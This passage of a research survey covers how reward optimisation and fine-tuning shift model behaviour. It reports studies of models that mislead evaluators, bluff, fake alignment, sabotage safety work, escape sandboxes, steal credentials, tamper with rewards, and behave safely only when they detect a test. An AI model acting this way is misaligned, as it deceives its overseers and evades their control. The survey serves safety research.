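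Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" restored some of the safety without any training. It cut one damaged model's compliance with harmful requests from 86% to 35%, and another's from 60% to 2%. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the link from recognition to refusal. As evidence, they show that the signal for refusal words still rises through the middle and late layers of a damaged model, but the signal for compliance overtakes it.

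They also copied the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the preference for refusal words over compliance words. This is weak evidence about where the damage lay, because the final layer's activations feed almost directly into the next-word probabilities. Copying them would restore the preference wherever the damage was.

Restoring a model's safe behaviour doesn't necessarily restore the surrounding region of parameter space in which that behaviour persists. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore tests repaired models by randomly changing their weights. It uses a score devised by Peng and colleagues, which averages the safety margin over the altered models and has a maximum of 100. The paper's own method scored 56.1, well above the alternatives, so models repaired in different ways can differ in how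 much further change to their weights they withstand.

Repair took this little training because the damage was visible and the right answer was known. If a damaged model gives a refusal a probability of 5%, the training loss on that refusal is about 3.0, which produces a large gradient. A covertly misaligned model might already give the same refusal a probability of 99.9% whenever it could be under test. The loss would then be about 0.001, and even ten thousand more examples would change the model very little.

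## Drift measured under learned preference rewards

Most experiments on how models leave the aligned region used supervised fine-tuning. The best-known experiment on optimising a learned reward measured how performance on the true objective changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. This is a simpler measure than honesty or refusals.

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters takes a huge number of judgements, because people have to rate the policy's outputs again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised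 a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's score for the policy's outputs.

The gold score rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the results, one for best-of-$n$ sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

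Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero where the divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, which is about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

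Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score began to decline later. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had found a stronger effect of capability outside language. They wrote nine faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes care and an Atari game. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of those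 it fell abruptly as the policy network grew. In one, the reward was average speed instead of commuting time. Small networks merged a car onto the motorway, while large ones kept it waiting on the slip road indefinitely so that other cars did not have to slow down. Smooth curves like those of Gao and colleagues may therefore hold only while the policy cannot find such a trick, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws could break down for models that can manipulate the proxy.

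Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as early stopping would have. It also gave a higher proxy score at a given divergence. This fits the theory that the penalised optimum raises the proxy with the least KL divergence, but does not do the same for the true objective. Gao and colleagues add that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

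### What a gold model cannot show

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward. Such changes are drift in the sense used here, but their experiment could detect them only as extra divergence. The gold score is a single number, so if the policy had become ruder or less candid in a way that neither reward model scored, the proxy and gold curves would not have changed.

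The experiment also doesn't measure the gap between what people choose and what they want. In an earlier project, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model fitted to those people's choices would have counted that as success. For the same reason, the experiment cannot detect errors that the gold and proxy models share, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

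Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy is the sum of the gold score $X$ and independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed, then the expected gold gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z))$. This share is one half when the variances are equal, and it is never negative, so the expected gold score doesn't fall as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that differed from anything in the reward model's training data.

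### Later scaling laws

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the penalised optimum so that the policy's log ratio to the reference policy serves as the reward, and fits that ratio directly to people's comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs, with the same rise and fall in quality. They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants called IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. They used GPT-4 to judge the results against the summaries in the dataset. With a weak penalty, the policy often performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

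The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the older best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well, so the data don't single out one curve. Model size mattered more here, as the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model hardly did so under IPO. In these methods the policy is also the reward model, so the difference may again come from the benefit of a larger reward model.

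Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, now propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible outputs are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy can learn about them only from $M$ comparisons. They prove that the average gain in gold reward is at most

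$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from $K$ is the gain that tilting achieves when rewards are normally distributed. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, and the best of that many draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ above average.

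Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. With $p = 1$, the data limit equals the divergence limit at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000. So 500 times as much data raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%. Moving the policy beyond those divergences can't raise the ceiling, though the bound doesn't imply that the gold score will fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, but $\sqrt{M}$ reached only 0.803 and $M$ only 0.571. When they added noise that flipped a third of the labels, the $R^2$ for $\sqrt{\log M}$ fell to about 0.95. They used no human judgements. Instead of training a policy, they selected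 among up to 8,192 outputs of a fixed model or reweighted them. Their results therefore cover selection but not spillover or training dynamics, which occur only when the weights change.

### Length

These laws describe how the true objective changes overall, but not which traits change with it. The traits that people most often cite as side effects of RLHF are length, sycophancy and persuasiveness, and the reward mostly favoured all three. Their growth is therefore mostly evidence of selection, and gives little reason to think that traits also change when the reward neither favours nor penalises them.

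The evidence is clearest for answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against rewards learned from three datasets of web questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). The correlation between answer length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72. To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also trained policies on a reward based only on closeness to a target length.

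| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The win rates came from AI judges that simulate human preferences, and such judges may favour long answers. But a preference for length can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training, yet their win rate was 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training on length alone must have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and pushed the policy towards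 more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rates for length-only training on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. Length-only training may have improved a trait that the reward didn't score, though longer answers may also just tend to be fuller.

The reward's error seems to cause the lengthening, because changing the error changes the drift. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), researchers trained a model on maths with a learned score that favoured short answers, and removed varying amounts of this bias. As they removed more, the change in response length went from −35.2% to −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. Full removal gave the best maths results but didn't keep length constant, so either the correction overshot or longer working earned more reward by being right more often.

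The problem persists in better models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe how policies still exploit a learned reward's bias towards verbosity. When they trained Qwen3-8B on a reward multiplied by a factor that shrinks as answers get longer, the policy gained as much reward as under ordinary training but wrote significantly shorter answers. So some of the usual lengthening is not needed for the gain in reward.

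Length is mainly a case of wrong scoring, one of the four ways a trait can relate to the reward, though there is some real correlation between length and quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length in DPO did not remove overoptimisation, so length isn't the only error that policies exploit.

Correcting a reward for length can cause drift in other traits. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a learned reward, with and without a per-token penalty. Without the penalty, the model's expressed confidence and its accuracy on factual questions stayed at their starting levels, though one might expect RLHF to damage both. With the penalty, answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy held. Lamparth and colleagues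 argue that optimisation pressure moved from length to a correlated feature. Caveats also use tokens, which the penalty makes scarce, so this may be an example of traits competing for a limited resource.

### Sycophancy

Whether reward models favour sycophantic replies varies from prompt to prompt. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring reply from more samples of an ordinary model increased sycophancy, while on the rest it reduced sycophancy. Both changes are in the direction expected from selecting for higher reward. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic over the full set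 of prompts than its supervised starting point, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training steps.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's tilt towards agreement to the people who compare answers. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of an agreeing reply beating a corrective one are positive. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing reply wins 60% of comparisons against each of nine corrective replies but only 1% against a tenth, superb one. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are $(9 \times 0.41 - 4.60)/10 \approx -0.09$, so the reward slightly favours correction on average.

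They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. ChatGPT users make this kind of judgement when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. OpenAI had added a reward based on these ratings to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, and it acknowledged that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

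A little arithmetic shows how that can happen. If training maximises $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, the covariance of a trait with the total reward is

$$w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r_2).$$

Suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.1 with the main reward and +0.2 with the thumbs reward. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy falls if the thumbs reward has less than half the weight of the main reward and rises if it has more, so changing the weights alone can reverse the drift.

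OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is an early assessment rather than an experimental result. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI published no runs with one change removed. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the user tests looked good. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On the Sunday night, before restoring the old weights, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, so at least some of the behaviour responded to instructions. If the explanation is right, this is another case of a reward that scores a trait wrongly rather than one that ignores it.

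### Persuasiveness without correctness

A policy that learns to convince its evaluators is a more worrying case, because people can then no longer notice that anything is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers, and another of the same size wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

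| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect programs more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The programming reward was a simple check rather than a learned model, but Wen and colleagues designed it to imitate how people test code. When they trained on correctness itself, wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the faulty reward, rather than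 reinforcement learning itself, appears to be responsible.

The size of the effect is in serious doubt, at least for the question-answering task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story and the policy saw only a short opening passage. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from that passage. In their reproduction, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They then reran the version with the general reward, giving both models the full story and switching to the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

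They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so they have no new figures for false approvals. They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the text again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompting must explain part of the difference. The programming result has had less scrutiny. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on the programs may have encouraged dense code.

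*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that truncation is common in practice and that real evaluators often can't check a long text either, and they stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. Their experiment shows what can happen when nobody checks the facts, but it isn't good evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

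The question-answering runs also included a trait that went almost unrewarded, correctness. The reward model never saw the story, so it could favour a persuasive argument but had almost no way to favour a correct one. Persuasiveness rose sharply, while correctness stayed roughly the same.

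## Drift in honesty, safety and motives measured under task rewards

Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning without a learned reward model, as Wen and colleagues did in the programming half of their experiment. Instead, a program scores the model's work, or another language model grades it against written criteria.

Selection and spillover also occur with task rewards, because neither depends on where the score comes from. The errors in the reward are different, though. A test suite doesn't reward flattery, but it may have a loophole that any human reader would notice. Developers also often leave out the KL penalty.

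### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

A program can often check one of the two possible answers to a question but not the other. Suppose a model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the function fails, a test can confirm this. Tests can't confirm that a function is correct, so a model rewarded on test results also gets the reward when it answers "correct" for a buggy function whose bug the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, call that answer a bluff and derive a condition under which training teaches it.

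Let a bluff pay $b$ for certain. An honest attempt pays $r$ if the checker accepts the counterexample, which happens with probability $p$. In a group of $n$ answers to one prompt, $k$ of them bluffs, the expected advantages under GRPO are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b).$$

The step therefore favours honesty when $pr/b$ exceeds 1. With $b = 0.8$, $r = 1$ and $p = 0.7$, a bluff earns 0.8 and an attempt earns 0.7 on average, so every mixed group pushes the model towards bluffing. If the model gets better at finding counterexamples and $p$ reaches 0.85, the same reward favours honesty.

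Functions that really are correct complicate this. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and making it more likely there also makes it more likely on buggy functions, which is spillover. The full condition for a step to raise honesty is

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ measures the pull from the functions on which "correct" is right. The success rate $\tilde p$ gives more weight to items on which the model still wavers between the two verdicts. If the model answers "buggy" with probability $h$, the item's push is proportional to $h(1-h)$, which is 0.25 when $h$ is one half and only about 0.02 when $h$ is 2%. The pull therefore fades as the model settles on the right verdict for correct functions.

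Bottman and Oblomkov ran their main tests on logic puzzles, where a 3-billion-parameter model had to say whether a goal followed from given facts and rules. They rewarded "derivable" answers that lacked a valid proof, to imitate the uncheckable verdict on code. They measured honesty as the share of underivable puzzles that the model called underivable. As a control, they ran a "lottery" that rewarded honest attempts at random, with an average reward that initially matched the checker's. The results for the easier puzzles follow.

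| Payoff ratio $pr/b$ at the start | Reward | Honesty during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Checker | Collapsed to 3% or less |
| 0.95 | Lottery | Collapsed in all four runs |
| 0.95 | Checker | Fell to 6–48%, then recovered to 68–85% |
| 1.07 and 1.25 | Checker | Fell from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98% |
| 1.6 to 3.0 | Checker | 97–100% at every evaluation |

The dip at 1.07 and 1.25 fits the full condition. At the start, $1 + \kappa$ was about 3.7, well above either ratio. It fell to the level of $\tilde p r/b$ between steps 11 and 18, and honesty in the training samples began to rise around step 30. The delay came partly from the optimiser's momentum, which prolonged the early push. A developer who tested honesty only during the dip would have thought training was steadily eroding it, while one who tested only before and after would have seen almost no change.

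At 0.95, bluffing earned slightly more reward at first, but the checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at making them. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, and honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing before the model had stopped making attempts. The lottery gave no more reward for a good attempt than for a bad one, so it couldn't drive the same improvement. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs ended honest and two ended in between. Average reward at the start of training therefore can't predict a run's final honesty.

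Increasing the reward for honesty can also lead models to call correct code buggy. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models learned to call buggy functions buggy, but they also began to do this with more of the correct functions. After 100 steps, the share of correct functions that they called correct had fallen from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. At a ratio of 2, this share hardly changed.

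These experiments rewarded false claims, so the scoring was wrong, and spillover explains the dip. They don't show that reinforcement learning erodes honesty by itself. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid proofs and refutations, the model stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout. Their models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of their threshold estimates come from single runs.

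### Questions that have no answer

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else gives no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. If every training problem has an answer, training also never rewards the model for saying that a question can't be answered.

In a 2025 study discussed by Bottman and Oblomkov, Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training data, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals. This suggests that refusals fell because the original training data lacked unanswerable problems.

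One could instead subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". Answering then earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is better than abstaining only if

$$\lambda < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 70% of its answers to school maths problems right, so the threshold was about 2.3. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it collapsed into saying it didn't know, even on problems it could often solve. Those claims of ignorance were also false, so a harsher penalty doesn't necessarily make a model more honest.

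### Beliefs about what the grader rewards

A model might be honest because its developers want honesty, or because it expects honesty to score well. The two motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards honesty. The second motive is reward-seeking, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes from reward hacking. A simulated boat that circles endlessly to collect points is hacking its reward, but it isn't seeking reward because it has no concept of reward. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking it if it could fake its test results but refrains because it thinks a grader would probably notice.

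To tell the motives apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then did the same task. The model counted as a reward-seeker to the extent that the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

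Each part of this design rules out another explanation. The documents covered users' preferences as well as the grader's; otherwise, a model that wanted to please users might have inferred that they liked the same style as the grader. The documents never described AI models following the preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models can recognise that as a test. When the prompt did state them, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user wanted.

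The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three harmless features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. The gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little or not at all.

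They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
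|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

With about 300 attempts in each condition, sampling error can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did afterwards (87%), so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The other copy changed much more, and almost stopped lying once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents greatly lowered the rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

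To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please one particular authority. On short programming tasks the result was the right authority every time, but on the other three evaluations the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. That training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

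The rise might also occur because later checkpoints learn more from the documents. The flat gaps between other authorities don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, and found that none adequately explained the rise.

The missing safety training limits what the result implies about released models. One reader of the study expected such training to make the leadership's preferences take precedence. All the checkpoints also came from a single run, so it is unclear how typical the trend is.

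### The replication on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) reported trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards. The effect did not replicate. vigji did the work during ARENA, an alignment engineering course, and published the code, documents and outputs.

The two results are compatible because the models and their training differ considerably. Olmo 3 comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o3, but it was a frontier model, and its checkpoints came from a production run. A model needs some concept of a grader before it can aim to satisfy one, and larger models may have a clearer concept. Olmo's training also included DPO on preference data before the verifiable rewards, and that DPO stage could have strengthened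 other motives.

The method could also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues got reliable results only after extensively revising their documents and training recipe, and they warn that a null result with a new model might reflect only a poor set-up. The signal can also be weak. Redwood had trained Kimi K2.5 to tamper with its tests, yet Højmark and colleagues found that the gap between grader and user on short programming tasks rose only from 0 to 7 points.

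If a replication measured four rates (two beliefs at two checkpoints) with 300 attempts each, and the rates were near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 11 points. An effect as large as the one in o3, where the gap in promise-breaking grew from 16 to 78 points, would be obvious, but one the size of the change in Kimi could easily be missed. The replication is therefore decent evidence against an effect as large as o3's in Olmo 3, provided that the documents changed the model's beliefs, but weak evidence against a small one.

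### From hacking the task to wider misconduct

Two Anthropic studies examined how far misconduct spreads once a model has learned to hack its reward.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model about possible hacks, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments they knew to be exploitable, taken from Anthropic's production training. One hack was to make the program exit early with a code that counted as passing the tests.

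The model learned to hack, and its behaviour also got worse on tasks unrelated to the hacks. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, 50% of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for the safety study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time by building a weaker tool for detecting misconduct. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025), further training on human feedback made the model seem aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved in programming contexts.

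The way the researchers described hacking during training strongly affected how much other misconduct followed. When a line in the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the model hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misconduct was 75% to 90% lower. When the prompt strictly forbade hacking and the model learned to hack anyway, sabotage and lying became more likely. A model that hacks after being told not to is also practising disobedience. Successful hacks earned the same reward in both cases, so the spread of misconduct must depend on whether the prompt allowed hacking as well as on the reward.

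The researchers had taught their model about the hacks in advance, which made the experiment somewhat artificial. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tried to more closely imitate a careless production run. They trained Hacker-Opus, a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus models, on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable.

In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. In one test it attacked another company's systems even after describing them as real. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint its training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

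The same model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would earn no reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. The 2025 model, by contrast, did sabotage research, so reward hacking doesn't always lead to the same kind of misalignment. The later model's misconduct is much closer to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured.

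Comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting checkpoint can't by itself show that hacking caused the differences between them, because Hacker-Opus had also had much more reinforcement learning. The best control would be a run of equal length on repaired versions of the same environments. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind real incidents in which AI agents attacked systems they weren't authorised to access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several incidents with its own models partly to lapses in operational security. It also identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems.

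Some readers doubt that reward hacking shows what motivates a model. In a discussion of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one commenter doubted that o3 would seize control of its own reward signal if it could. In the commenter's view, o3's goal is to solve the task, and it has that goal only in certain coding contexts. The commenter still thought that reinforcement learning could turn more capable models into at least partial reward-seekers.

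### Runs that left safety mostly intact

Researchers outside Anthropic have found the spread harder to produce. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the 2025 study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming contest problems and two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to hack, but wider misconduct was much less consistent. The worst examples came from models told about the hacks in the prompt, while some models that had learned about them from documents misbehaved more often overall. The smallest model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, was among the most misaligned.

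*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) reports a clearer null result in models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. If that result holds up, the documents about hacking may have contributed to the misconduct in the earlier study. But the Hacker-Opus results suggest that such documents aren't necessary for severe misconduct, at least in a much larger model with far more training.

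When a model doesn't hack its reward, its safety often changes little, as with the fully trained Qwen2.5 model that Ye and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was mostly benign, which also suggests a small change. Reinforcement learning tends to preserve earlier skills too, but this is only weak evidence that it preserves honesty.

These results count against the strong claim that optimising any incomplete reward reliably ruins a model's values. They are less informative about behaviour that is rare or depends on circumstances. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 tests, its true rate on such tests could still be about 1%. Hacker-Opus would also pass many ordinary safety tests, because it misbehaved only when a grader or a reward gave it a reason to.

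Null results from single runs need particular care, because a run that ends without hacking may have ended too soon. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs of two small Qwen3 models on coding problems with planted loopholes. They noted the step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. That step varied widely between training recipes, and also between runs of the same recipe. When they used the median of five runs to predict the median of five more with the same recipe, the prediction was off by 24% on average. Models that hacked more before training didn't always reach that step earlier.

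### Telling no drift from drift that tests miss

A model's safety score can stay level or rise while its behaviour gets worse on prompts it doesn't classify as tests. Suppose a model always behaves safely on prompts it classifies as tests, and 80% of the time on others. If it classifies 20% of the prompts in a safety evaluation as tests, it scores 84%. If training raises that share to 40% and lowers its safety on the other prompts to 75%, its score rises to 85%.

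Training on verifiable rewards can increase suspicion in this way. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* discusses two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo that differ only in about three extra weeks of such training. The later version's outputs mentioned testing roughly twice as often, and researchers at Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute have found that this kind of awareness inflates measured safety. vigji found no reward-seeking in the same model family. The two findings are compatible because a model can detect a test without seeking reward, but they show that a null result on one trait is weak evidence about related traits.

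Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that the problem is built into training. In their example, an email agent negotiates deals and must not disclose confidential messages. In 10 of 100 scored negotiations, the only way to close the deal is a leak that nobody will notice. An agent that never leaks gets no reward in those ten, while one that leaks only when it won't be caught closes all ten. The two behave identically in the other 90. Training therefore favours the second agent, and the training records show no violation by either. Baum and colleagues conclude that no behavioural evaluation can show that a model would comply when unobserved, because running the evaluation means observing the model.

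That conclusion seems too strong in practice, because the second agent has to recognise when it is being watched. If it mistakes a test for real use 1% of the time, and leaks whenever it does, 500 independent tests would have a 99.3% chance of catching it at least once. Baum and colleagues could reply that nobody knows the rate of such mistakes, and that it may shrink as models improve. Their argument is also about which policy training favours, and they don't claim that every trained model behaves like the second agent.

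A better approach is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. If training has left a model's honesty intact, it should stay honest whether it believes the grader rewards honesty or a finished task. If its honesty depends on the grader, it should behave differently under the two beliefs, as the late o3 checkpoint did. A null result is convincing only if the same test detects reward-seeking in a version of the model where it has been planted. Researchers would also need evidence that the model had adopted the new beliefs, because models sometimes recall the documents when asked directly but not while working on a task.

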